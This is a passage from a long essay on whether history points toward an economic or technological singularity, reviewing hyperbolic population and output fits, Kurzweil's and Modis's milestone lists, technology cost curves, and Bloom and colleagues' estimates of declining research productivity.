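Growth sped up by a factor of about 400 over the whole span. The ratio in the last column varied between 1 and 10 before AD 1 but has stayed within a factor of three since then, which is why von Foerster's curve fits his 24 estimates so well. The population grew only about a third as fast in the first millennium AD as in the millennium before, although it was more than three times as large.

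Kremer's other test compares isolated regions instead of using world totals. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. For roughly 10,000 years, hardly any inventions could pass between them. If population density was at first about the same everywhere, the larger landmasses began with more people. When European ships ended the isolation, the regions' levels of technology ranked in the same order as their size. The Old World was the most advanced, the Americas had farming and cities, the Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and the Tasmanians had fewer kinds of tools. The people of Flinders Island had died out long before. In a passage quoted in Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic*, Kremer argues that such facts are hard to reconcile with models in which technological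 change does not depend on population.

Five places would line up this way by chance only once in 120 times. But a large landmass also has more climates and more plants and animals worth domesticating, and five cases are too few to separate the effect of those advantages from the effect of having more people. The ranking also does not require a singularity, because any model in which more people find more ideas predicts it, including Lee's, where growth rises only with the logarithm of population.

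### Output instead of population

Once people began to turn new technology into higher incomes instead of larger families, population became a poor measure of what they could do, so later authors used world output instead. But DeLong built his output series for the distant past from population estimates and assumed that most people lived near subsistence, so a hyperbola in ancient output mostly reproduces the one in population.

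*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) used DeLong's series to argue that growth had not been hyperbolic. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with estimates from genetics, such as a population of about 10,000 two million years ago, and fitted the 54 data points with a sum of four exponentials. The average error was 1.8 percent, against 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. The comparison somewhat favours the exponentials, because four of them need eight parameters and a simple hyperbola needs three. One of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no recognisable era, and Hanson thought it was only smoothing the change from farming to industry.

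He preferred a version with only hunting, farming and industry, in which the change from one era to the next can be sudden or slow. Its estimates for hunting and farming are close to the doubling times he gave in IEEE Spectrum, but its industrial era has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years and becomes dominant only in 2020. World output has not begun to double that quickly, and it took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, by Open Philanthropy's figures.

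Hanson also offered a reason why growth might jump. A faster way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density, and may then exist on a small scale long before it affects the economy as a whole. He tentatively suggested that the industrial era's faster growth came from knowledge spreading through networks of specialists, citing the number of scientific journals, which had doubled about every 15 years since 1750. If he is right, people have already produced one growth jump by changing how they do research. He estimated that another jump like the earlier ones would make the economy double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The estimate rests on only three earlier jumps, one of them from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations. It is also hard to imagine human researchers keeping up such a pace.

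Johansen and Sornette kept the hyperbolic curve and estimated when it would reach its singularity. They fitted curves to world population and output since the year 0 and to stock indices, including a Dow Jones series extended back to 1790. The date was very hard to estimate. Curves with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 all captured the acceleration in population, and when the date was fitted along with the rest of the curve, the result was 2078. They then added oscillations that become quicker as the critical date approaches, and got 2052 ± 10 for both population and the economy. The oscillations account for much of the scatter around the curve, but they also make it easier to fit noise, so the ten-year error probably understates the uncertainty.

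Johansen and Sornette interpreted the singularity in their equations as a change of regime, not a literal infinity. Similarly, the equations for a material can give an infinite value at the temperature where it changes state. Population growth had peaked around 1970, some 80 years before their critical date, and they concluded that the world had probably already entered the transition.

The most careful of these fits is Roodman's. Earlier authors had drawn a smooth curve and treated every departure from it as a separate error, although a plague or a lucky invention changes all later growth. Roodman borrowed mathematics that economists use for share prices, in which random shocks arrive at every moment and feed into what follows. In simplified form, his equation is

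growth rate = sY^B + δ + random shock,

where Y is world output, s and δ are constants, and B measures how strongly size feeds back into growth, with a singularity possible at any value above zero. On output estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019, he found B = 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so doubling the economy multiplies the first term by about 1.5. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way.

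Starting from output in 2019, Roodman's fitted model gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 of avoiding the infinity, although he had hoped that randomness would make it avoidable. That estimate assumes that the equation is right and will stay right, and his own checks gave reasons to doubt this. He fitted the model to the data up to each date and compared its forecast for the next date with what happened. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, and all four values since 1990 were low. If the model were correct, high and low values would be scattered at random. Growth in the nineteenth century was thus faster than the earlier pattern implied, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than the pattern implies.

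He does not expect infinite output either, since new technology takes time to spread. In a version of his model where production uses up natural resources, the explosion turns into a collapse. He takes the fit as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and names artificial intelligence as the most likely cause of another speed-up.

### How much the ancient figures can bear

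In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the sources of these series and found little support for a long-standing hyperbolic trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Even in the 1970s, he recalled, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 percent.

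The population estimate for AD 1 shows how much depends on such guesses. With Kremer's figure of 170 million, the population grew about 1.6 times as fast over the next 1,500 years as over the previous 10,000. With 231 million the two rates would be equal, and with a larger number growth would have slowed. Johansen and Sornette start from about 300 million. People have found hyperbolas in both series, but whether growth sped up at all between the first farmers and the Renaissance depends on which one is used.

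Garfinkel also fitted the growth equation to Kremer's series using only the years up to 1700. The exponent corresponding to B was between −0.2 and 0.5. This range includes zero, which means exponential growth, and is well below the value of about one that von Foerster and Kremer found. The strong feedback in their fits therefore comes largely from the centuries after 1700.

He thought a one-off transition explained the record at least as well. Growth might have been slow and irregular for thousands of years, then risen to a new level within a few centuries as trade, education, energy and attitudes to progress changed together. Some of the rise may have had little to do with a growing number of inventors. For example, potatoes and maize from the Americas probably helped feed the population surge after 1500. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) gives this view some support from productivity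 data. In its model, TFP rises by a roughly constant absolute amount each year, and that amount steps up around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to show acceleration, but argued that discarding them only returns people to their earlier beliefs. He thought continuous acceleration with random shocks was the simpler starting point, because a sequence of three exponentials has more adjustable parameters and fits the data after 1500 badly. Garfinkel answered that nobody should expect a clean sum of exponentials in the middle of a transition, and that the histories of foraging, farming and industrial societies look too different for one equation. Garfinkel concluded that the two views were about equally plausible.

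Roodman objected, in another comment on Garfinkel's post, that any positive B leads to a singularity, so rejecting B = 1 does not rule one out. His own estimate of 0.55 is just above Garfinkel's range, and they used different series, so the early data hardly distinguish weak feedback from none. He admitted that growth may speed up in episodes, but noted that a series of ever faster episodes can also end in something like a singularity. *A note on historical economic growth*, on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, makes a similar point using Hanson's forecast of doubling times of two weeks or less. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes a more modest argument, that growth has sped up before, so even someone who trusts none of the models should give some probability to its happening again.

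These replies support the possibility of another speed-up more than they support a human-made singularity. If acceleration came from a continuous loop between population and ideas, it should end when population growth does. If it came from a few separate changes in how people live and work, another could still happen with a stable population. But two or three past cases give very little basis for estimating when it would come or how large it would be.

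### A hyperbola that begins around 1700

Yakovenko refitted the population record using data up to 2023. He plotted 1/N, where N is population, because if N follows the hyperbola N = C/(t₀ − t), 1/N falls along a straight line and reaches zero at t₀. He found that the population grew exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BC, multiplying by 2.7 roughly every 2,800 years. Growth then slowly accelerated along a hyperbola that would have reached infinity only in 3130. Around 1693, the line for 1/N became four times as steep, on course to reach zero in 2030. Had the older curve continued, about 0.8 billion people would be alive today.

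This places the pattern von Foerster found in about three centuries of history rather than twenty. It agrees with Garfinkel's regression, though both use rough population estimates for the years before 1800. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, noting that carbon dioxide in the air rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000. This explanation fits poorly before 1800 because, as Garfinkel told Christiano, coal mattered little to the world economy before the nineteenth century. It is more plausible after 1800, but the linear relationship may mean only that more people burned more fuel.

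After 2000 the population fell below the hyperbola. Yakovenko therefore replaced the singularity with a peak, using the formula

N = C / √((t₀ − t)² + τ²),

where τ is 32 years. Far from t₀ this is almost the same as the hyperbola, and at t₀ it reaches a maximum of 8.23 billion instead of infinity. The data did not choose 2030 as the year of the peak, because any curve of this form peaks exactly where the old one would have become infinite. It is also symmetrical, so it puts the population of 2060 back at its level in 2000. The predicted maximum looks too low as well. With 8.06 billion people in 2023 and growth of about 1 percent a year, the population would pass 8.23 billion in roughly two years.

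Other formulas can describe the same slowdown. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, use an equation in which the growth rate changes exponentially with population, and von Foerster's formula approximates one of its cases. To match the record, they switch the constant that controls this feedback from positive to negative around 1970. The equation does not explain this change, but they mention the worldwide rise in education as a possible cause.

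### The "cancelled" singularity

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the best-known interpretation of this turning point in 2019, in Slate Star Codex's *1960*. He plotted the world economy's doubling time across history and found a nearly straight line heading for zero in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960 the doubling time stopped falling. He attributes this to the demographic transition, in which richer families had fewer children, so wealth no longer produced researchers at the same rate and the singularity was "cancelled".

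One objection to Alexander's graph is that it measures time in years before 2020, which spreads out the most recent points and squeezes the old ones together, so a different reference year would change its shape. Alexander replied that plotting doubling times against the size of the economy gives a similar pattern. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* did this with DeLong's data and also found that growth rates rose roughly in line with size. This method doesn't need a reference year, but it still relies on ancient figures from the series that Garfinkel criticised.

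The break is real at least for population, whose growth rate peaked in the late 1960s and then fell. But population could not have followed the hyperbola for much longer even if people had kept having large families. Von Foerster's formula would have required growth of 4 percent a year in 2002 and 14 percent in 2020, and humans cannot reproduce that fast. The demographic transition therefore ended hyperbolic growth a few decades early at most.

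Research probably was not running away before 1960 either. Much of the population surge in the twentieth century came from falling death rates, as medicine, sanitation and better farming reached more of the world. The spread of existing technology can speed up world growth even if people at the frontier are inventing at a steady pace. Roodman notes that output per person in the United States, which has been near the frontier for most of the period, has grown at a remarkably steady rate of about 1.7 percent a year since 1820. A runaway in research should have raised the growth rate there.

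Rich societies might have made up for having fewer children by spending more on research. Roodman's model allows for this because people reinvest output in machines, education and technology as well as in raising children. With his illustrative numbers, the economy can explode for any β below 10. He adapts the estimates of Bloom and colleagues to his model, measuring research effort by spending adjusted for consumer prices, and gets a β of 4. An explosion is therefore possible in his model even though ideas are getting harder to find.

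However, that result depends on population growing faster as output rises. If population growth is set independently of output, the same equations explode only when β is below about 2.6. At a β of 4, output eventually grows at roughly twice the rate of population, and if population stops growing, output growth fades. Alexander's explanation of why the acceleration ended is therefore better supported than his claim that it was heading toward a singularity.

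## Milestone lists and technology performance curves

Population and output are only indirect measures of technology. Other writers have tried to measure it directly, either by listing important inventions and measuring the time between them, or by tracking how fast particular technologies improve. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts a similar attempt from 1904, when the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He later expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

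### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The best-known modern version is Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He accepts that no single technology improves exponentially forever. Each follows an S-curve: it improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limit. But he argues that when one method reaches its limit, people switch to another, which they develop using tools built with the old one. Engineers use today's computers to design the next ones, for example. Success also attracts money, so each round of development has more resources than the last.

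Kurzweil's main evidence is a plot of the computing speed that $1,000 could buy, based on 49 machines built over the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Progress sped up through four changes of technology. Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

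This is a good answer to the objection that every exponential trend ends, if a replacement technology is always available. Computing has had one each time, but nothing has replaced the jet airliner for travel from New York to San Francisco, Jones's example of a field that got stuck.

Kurzweil also gives a simple model. Computing power per dollar is proportional to W, the knowledge of how to build computers, and W grows in proportion to the computing power in use. With constant spending on computers, this gives

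dW/dt = cW,

which is exponential growth. If spending N grows exponentially too, the equation becomes dW/dt = cNW, and the growth rate of knowledge itself rises exponentially. (The solution he prints has t² in the exponent, which grows more slowly than the double exponential he intended, but the equation does produce a double exponential.) Neither version reaches infinity on a finite date, and Kurzweil says that growth rates would stay finite. People do not appear in the equations. The model assumes that twice as much computing produces new knowledge twice as fast, however long people take to think of something worth computing.

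Kurzweil extends the argument to technology as a whole, claiming that the rate of progress doubles every decade and that the twenty-first century will therefore see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. That figure comes from counting every year of a decade at the rate reached by the decade's end: 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is closer to 15,000. Kurzweil does not expect unaided people to achieve this. He writes that "unenhanced humans" will clearly be unable to think fast enough to keep up, and his singularity depends on people merging with their machines.

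### Milestones on a logarithmic scale

The claim about technology as a whole needs evidence from outside computing. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) uses lists of milestones as that evidence. His plot "Countdown to Singularity" shows each milestone as a point, with its age on the horizontal axis and the time until the next milestone on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten. The time between milestones shrinks from two billion years, between the origin of life and the first complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points in between lie close to a straight line.

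On such a plot, a line with a slope of one means that each gap is a fixed fraction of the milestone's age. If the fraction is one half, milestones fall 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago, and infinitely many would fit before the present. The milestone plot therefore implies a hyperbola with a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil's own equations for computing do not support a claim that strong.

The intervals between milestones could shrink because progress sped up, or because people who compile lists remember recent events better. Suppose important events have always happened at a constant rate, and an event's chance of making the list is inversely proportional to its age. On average, the list will contain as many events from between 100 and 1,000 years ago as from between 1,000 and 10,000 years ago. The gaps between listed events will shrink just as they do in the plot, and the curve will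 head for infinity in the year someone compiled the list. Some of the acceleration is surely real, since people used much the same stone tools for hundreds of thousands of years, but the plot cannot show how much.

The physicist Theodore Modis, who collected much of the data Kurzweil used, raises this doubt in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He recalls someone telling him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what either was.

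Modis began with 302 events from about fifteen timelines. Only one timeline, the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", gave dates all the way from the Big Bang to the twentieth century. Modis dated another timeline himself, a third consisted of his own guesses, and some data came from a class assignment a biology professor posted online. He sorted the events into time intervals on a logarithmic scale and turned the clusters into 28 "canonical milestones".

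That step requires deciding what counts as one event. Milestone 6 combines the Cambrian explosion with the first vertebrates, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which appeared over some 200 million years. The twentieth century gets separate milestones for modern physics and the car, for DNA and the transistor, and for the Internet. If every milestone covered 200 million years, all of human history would fit into one. Using wider intervals for older events also tends to space milestones evenly on a logarithmic scale, whichever events are included.

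### S-curves through the same points

Modis objects that growth in nature follows S-curves, which look exponential early on. In the simplest S-curve, the logistic, a quantity grows at a rate proportional to both its current size and the room left below a ceiling. When the quantity reaches 13 percent of the ceiling, an exponential curve matched to its early growth is only 15 percent higher. If an observer first notices the difference at that point, the quantity may still increase sevenfold, but it will not grow without limit.

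To apply this to milestones, he defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all milestones are equally important, so his measure of change is one divided by the time until the next milestone. An exponential and a logistic both fit the results, but their forecasts are very different. He calls his statistical reasons for preferring the logistic weak.

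| Milestone | Year by the exponential fit | Year by the logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

The exponential fit predicted a new milestone every six days by 2022, and infinite change less than a year later. In a later update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that none of the first three milestones it predicted had appeared. The exponential has clearly failed, but its failure does not show that the logistic is correct. Someone compiling the list today might add the AI systems of the 2020s, which came too late to match the exponential's first predicted milestones and too early to match the logistic's.

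S-curves have also been poor predictors of ceilings. In 2005 Modis concluded that American internet use had reached its ceiling at 72 percent of the population, but it has since passed 90 percent. Kurzweil argues that when one S-curve flattens, another begins. Modis replies that such a series lies within a larger S-curve, which will also flatten. He may be right, but no one can tell from early data how high the larger curve will go.

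*Biocosmology* and related work treat milestones as products of combination, and *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* applies that idea to Modis's list. The paper finds that milestones appear at a rate of

2.054 / (2029 − t) per year,

where t is the calendar year. A second list, by the physicist Alexander Panov, gives almost the same curve, with a singularity in 2027. The first date depends on an arbitrary choice. Modis counted ages back from 2000, while the paper counts the same ages from 2020, which moves the Internet milestone from 1995 to 2015. With Modis's starting year, the same curve would reach infinity in 2009.

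The paper's more useful result is that milestones and population follow different curves, although earlier authors had treated them as one process. Population grows hyperbolically, but for milestones only the rate does, and their total rises logarithmically as the singularity approaches. Between 1,000 years and one year before its singularity, a hyperbolic population grows a thousandfold, while the milestone formula adds only about 14 events. In the model, combinations of two are enough to produce the population curve, but the milestone curve requires combinations of every size. The fit only describes the milestone list, because the paper names no mechanism by which, say, the Cambrian explosion and the invention of writing would combine.

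The same equations need not produce a singularity. The paper treats US patents as combinations of the technology codes that classify them. Until 1980 the number of codes grew by a steady amount each year, so the model gives exponential growth in patents, which matches the record since 1900.

### Huebner's count of innovations per head

Huebner (2005) reached the opposite conclusion from a much longer list in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*. He took 7,198 events since the mid-fifteenth century from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by the world's population. Innovation per person peaked in 1873 on his fitted curve and fell throughout the twentieth century. He estimated that technology had reached 85 percent of its economic limit, the point beyond which further advances cost too much to be worthwhile, and would reach 95 percent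 in 2038. He also considered another explanation for the decline, that people were nearing the limits of the human brain.

His second measure, US patents per resident, peaked in 1916. Bailey (2005) points out in *Creative Accounting* that it had fallen by half by 1985 but had recovered to three quarters of its peak by 1999. A bell curve that heads towards zero does not predict such a recovery.

The total number of innovations kept rising while the number per head fell. At its peak, Huebner's curve gives about 16 events a year for every billion people, or about 22 a year worldwide. By 2005 the rate had fallen to seven per billion, according to a New Scientist article reprinted as Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), but the population was 6.4 billion, so the total was about 45 events a year. Some of the recent events were minor. Huebner noted that the book listed 37 separate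 events involving space shuttle missions, and argued that removing such repeats would make the decline steeper. However, historians may not yet have recognised the importance of recent inventions, which would make the decline look too steep.

Even if the counts are right, they do not imply a limit to technology. If each innovation is a constant percentage improvement, as in Bloom and colleagues' definition of an idea, technology can keep growing exponentially while the number of innovations per person falls. Huebner assumed that, without a limit, innovations per person would rise exponentially.

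The Kurzweil Library's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005) quotes Kurzweil's objection that the list is arbitrary and has "no basis as a measure of innovation". His own milestone plot is open to the same objection. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler more constructively suggested tracking capabilities such as transport speed, data transmission and the cost of computing. He added that only some of these had followed exponential trends.

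### Measured performance

In *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology* (2011), Béla Nagy and colleagues tested six long data series on storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which went back to the nineteenth century. In all six they could reject steady exponential growth, but they could not reject faster growth with shrinking doubling times. This supports Kurzweil's claim about computing and extends it to storage and communications. However, the result does not predict future growth, and all six series come from an unusually fast-moving field.

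J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond covered a wider range in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), using cost records for 66 technologies. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant average amount plus a random shock. They pretended to stand at many points in the past, forecast later costs from earlier ones, and found that the errors were about as large as the model predicted. In its simplest version, the variance of the error is

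K² (τ + τ²/m),

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend.

Suppose a cost falls by about 10 percent a year, K is 15 percent, and the forecaster has 20 years of data. The central forecast for 20 years ahead is then 14 percent of today's cost, and an error of one standard deviation either way gives a range from 5 to 35 percent. Trends are therefore useful for forecasting, but the margins of error are wide. Because the model assumes a constant average rate of improvement, its success is not evidence of acceleration.

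A steady curve for one technology is even weaker evidence about the whole economy. ITIF's *Is Technological Change Speeding Up?* (2013) argues that processing power is a poor guide to economic value. If firms spend 3 percent of their budgets on computing and its price falls by 30 percent a year, their total costs fall by about 0.9 percent a year. If that share stays constant, an exponential fall in the price of computing adds a constant amount to growth. If the share shrinks as computing gets cheaper, the same fall in price adds less over time.

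Research has a similar bottleneck. If a project takes 100 days, 20 of them for calculation and 80 for people to think and run experiments, infinitely fast computers would cut it only to 80 days. Further gains would require faster progress in the human part. (Moore's law also took a growing research effort to maintain, which the performance curve leaves out.)

The choice of technologies also matters, because curves chosen for their steep rise cannot show how fast the average technology improves. Crooked Timber's *Singularity draft review* (2005) considered Moore's law the only part of Kurzweil's case worth taking seriously, and said that nanotechnology had so far produced much hype and little real progress.

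### The complexity brake

In a 2011 article, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves questioned whether better tools keep making the next discovery easier. They argued that science runs into a "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation. In the idea production function, this means a positive β for brain science.

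*The Singularity Isn't Near* disputes Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes the argument, human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. Programmers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science, and the article argues that more data would not be enough. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes its comparison with a bird. Even someone who knew the bird's complete anatomy could not simulate its flight without knowing how the parts work together.

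In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the book and had ignored its arguments. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes one of Kurzweil's arguments against the brain's supposed complexity, which is that the brain's design has to fit into the genome. The genome compresses to only about 50 million bytes, which he considered manageable.

That limits the length of the instructions for growing a brain, but short instructions can produce something very hard to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, and people are still learning about the game after centuries of study. Allen and Greaves's argument is weaker where it links AI so closely to brain science. AI has since advanced mostly by the third route, as engineers trained large networks on data without a detailed theory of the brain. Neuroscientists still face the difficulty Allen and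 Greaves described, because a network trained on text does not explain how neurons produce thought.

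## Output per researcher in industries, firms and whole economies

Performance curves cannot test Allen and Greaves's claim that science gets harder as it advances, because they leave out how many people worked on each improvement. Bloom and colleagues measured results and effort together in a 2017 working paper, which the *American Economic Review* published in revised form in 2020. In nearly every case they examined, a constant number of researchers could not keep something improving at a constant percentage rate, contrary to Romer's model. Fort and colleagues later counted ideas in another way and found no general decline. Their dispute matters because runaway growth with a fixed research workforce needs a negative β.

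### Measuring effort in researchers

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the yearly percentage improvement in something divided by the number of effective researchers working on it. If 100 researchers improve a product by 2 percent a year, and 400 researchers later improve it by the same 2 percent, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts effective researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of such people the money could have hired, even if part of it paid for equipment. Adjusting the spending for consumer prices instead would bias the test. As an economy gets richer, wages rise faster than prices, so the same 100 people cost more each year even after the adjustment. Research productivity would then seem to fall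 even in Romer's model, where it is constant.

Using wages also partly adjusts for differences in talent. If the best people become researchers first, later recruits should earn less and so add less to measured effort.

### The American economy since the 1930s

For the United States as a whole, TFP growth in each decade measures the results of research, and investment in "intellectual property products" measures the effort. This investment is mostly research and development (R&D) but also includes software, books and films. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3 percent a year. TFP growth fell by almost half, whereas it would have risen 23-fold if research productivity had stayed constant. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, or 5.1 percent a year, a rate that halves it in less than 14 years.

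TFP growth recovered in the 1990s, rising more than research effort did, so research productivity was slightly higher than in the 1980s. But by the 2000s, research productivity was an eighth of its 1960s level.

Counting only American researchers might distort the result, since American companies also use foreign ideas. In Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, the number of researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, grew 3.4-fold after 1981. With China and Russia included, the total grew 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015 alone. With these broader counts, the fall in research productivity would be about as large as with the American count, or larger.

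National figures alone cannot settle the matter, because research productivity could still be constant for each product, as in the models of Young and Peretto. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied particular industries.

### Chips, crops and medicine

Moore's law is their clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, which is continuous growth of about 35 percent a year. Over the same period, research effort at the main chip companies and their equipment suppliers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by the same factor. The fall is 8-fold if each company's spending counts only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, and 26-fold on a broad definition of relevant research. For Intel alone it is 347-fold, but that figure is misleading because Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971.

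Results for farm research were less uniform. Average American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 percent a year. Between 1969 and 2009, the research effort to breed better corn and soybeans rose more than 23-fold, and research productivity fell 52-fold for corn and 19-fold for soybeans. If research on pests and weeds is included, the falls are 12-fold and 6-fold. On that broader definition, research productivity for cotton rose by 1.3 percent a year. Yields also depend on weather and on what farmers choose to plant, although Bloom and colleagues smoothed out most of the weather's effect.

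Pharmaceutical companies increased their research effort 9-fold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend until a late rise. Approvals per effective researcher had fallen 11-fold by 2007 but then recovered somewhat, so the fall over the whole period was 5-fold.

A count of drugs gives minor and major treatments equal weight, so they also estimated the years of life saved as mortality from particular diseases fell. For each disease, they multiplied its share of all deaths by the years of life lost per death and by the percentage fall in mortality from it. For example, if a disease causes 20 percent of deaths, ten years of life are lost per death, and mortality from it falls by 5 percent, the gain is 0.2 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.1 years per person.

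"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort on a disease by the number of scientific publications or clinical trials. In 1985, each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one. For breast cancer, it fell from around 16 years to less than one. However, research productivity for both had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so a field can get easier before it gets harder. Between 1975 and 2006, research productivity for all cancers fell 4.8-fold when measured per trial, but only 1.2-fold when measured per publication. The number of trials may also have grown partly because standards of proof became stricter, which would not mean that cures had become harder to find.

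### Companies and the estimates of β

To see whether these industries were typical, Bloom and colleagues studied companies listed on American stock exchanges. They measured the results of research by growth in sales, market value, employment and sales per worker. Among the 469 companies whose sales they could follow over three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold on average and research productivity fell 9.2-fold. Research productivity rose at only 12 percent of these companies.

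This evidence is weaker than the evidence on chips. Companies often grow quickly when young and slow down once they have won most of their market, whether or not ideas get harder to find. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a company shrank, though the decline in output per researcher remains large under a looser rule.

Their estimates of β assume that λ equals one, so that twice as many effective researchers produce twice the growth at a given level of technology. Dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of whatever is improving then gives β. For chips this is 6.8 / 35, or about 0.2. For the whole economy, a fall of 5.1 percent and TFP growth of about 1.64 percent give 3.1. (The 2017 draft had 3.4.)

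The last column below tests the wage adjustment. If more people of average ability went to college over the decades, graduate pay understates how fast the cost of a researcher of constant ability rose. The online appendix therefore repeats the calculations with annual wage growth one percentage point higher, and again with output per person in place of wages.

| What improves | Yearly change in research productivity | β | β with other wage measures |
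|---|---|---|---|
| US TFP, 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 3.1 | 2.5 to 2.6 |
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | −9.9% to −6.2% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 3.7 to 6.4 |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | −7.3% to −4.4% | 3.8 to 6.3 | 2.8 to 5.5 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | −6.1% to −3.3% | 3.7 to 6.8 | 2.4 to 5.7 |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | −0.9 to 2.5 | −1.8 to 1.8 |
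| Listed companies, three decades | −14.5% to −4.5% | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.8 to 1.7 |

Cotton is the only case with a negative β, and only on the broader definition of research. Taken literally, a negative β would mean that growth in cotton yields could keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers. But β is positive when only breeding research is counted, so the negative estimate is poor evidence for runaway growth even in cotton.

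Chips have the lowest positive β, but their research productivity fell faster than the economy's because the industry increased its research so quickly and advanced so far, and ideas get harder to find with each advance. Even a β of 0.2 matters over several decades. If the industry had kept its 1971 research effort and β had been 0.2, growth in chip density would have fallen from 35 percent a year to about 9 percent by 2014. Density would have risen about a thousandfold instead of more than three-million-fold.

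The size of β also depends on the unit of measurement. If a chip's usefulness rises only with the tenth root of its transistor count, β is 2 for usefulness and 0.2 for density. This kind of rescaling cannot change the sign of β.

Lowering λ also lowers β. With λ at 0.75, the national figure for β is about 2.4, and one column of the earlier table of steady growth rates uses this pair of values. Growth prospects hardly change, because they depend on the ratio of λ to β. Bloom and colleagues preferred λ = 1 partly because their wage adjustment already allows for less talented recruits, and partly because economists do not agree on another value.

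They also mention causes other than a shortage of ideas. Established companies may do more "defensive" research to protect their markets, and governments may have cut back on the basic research that others build on. Either could lower research productivity even if discoveries were no harder to make than before, and better policy could then reverse some of the decline.

### Patents per research dollar

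Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth. Fort and colleagues instead used patents to examine the two separately. They first asked whether research still produces as many patents as it used to, then whether patents are still associated with growth.

They linked US patents to census records of nearly all private American companies with employees, starting in 1977. Their analysis covers patent applications up to 2016, before AI systems supplied many research ideas, so it essentially reflects human-driven research. Earlier studies often used only listed companies or manufacturers, which both became less representative over time. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from over 70 percent in the 1970s to 30 percent in the 2010s.

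Because many patents are worth little, Fort and colleagues added two measures of quality. One counts citations from other companies' patents in the first five years. The other counts "breakthrough" patents, the 5 percent of all patents that score highest for having text that differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

Total research spending, adjusted for consumer prices, nearly tripled over the period. Patents per research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level, and citations per dollar also rose. Breakthroughs per dollar rose and then fell, but ended above their starting level. The price adjustment does not explain the difference from Bloom and colleagues' findings. If researchers' pay rises faster than prices, adjusting for wages instead would show a smaller increase in research effort and a larger rise in patents per unit of effort.

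The choice of companies explains part of it. Among listed companies alone, patents per research dollar ended lower than they began, although citations and breakthroughs per dollar rose.

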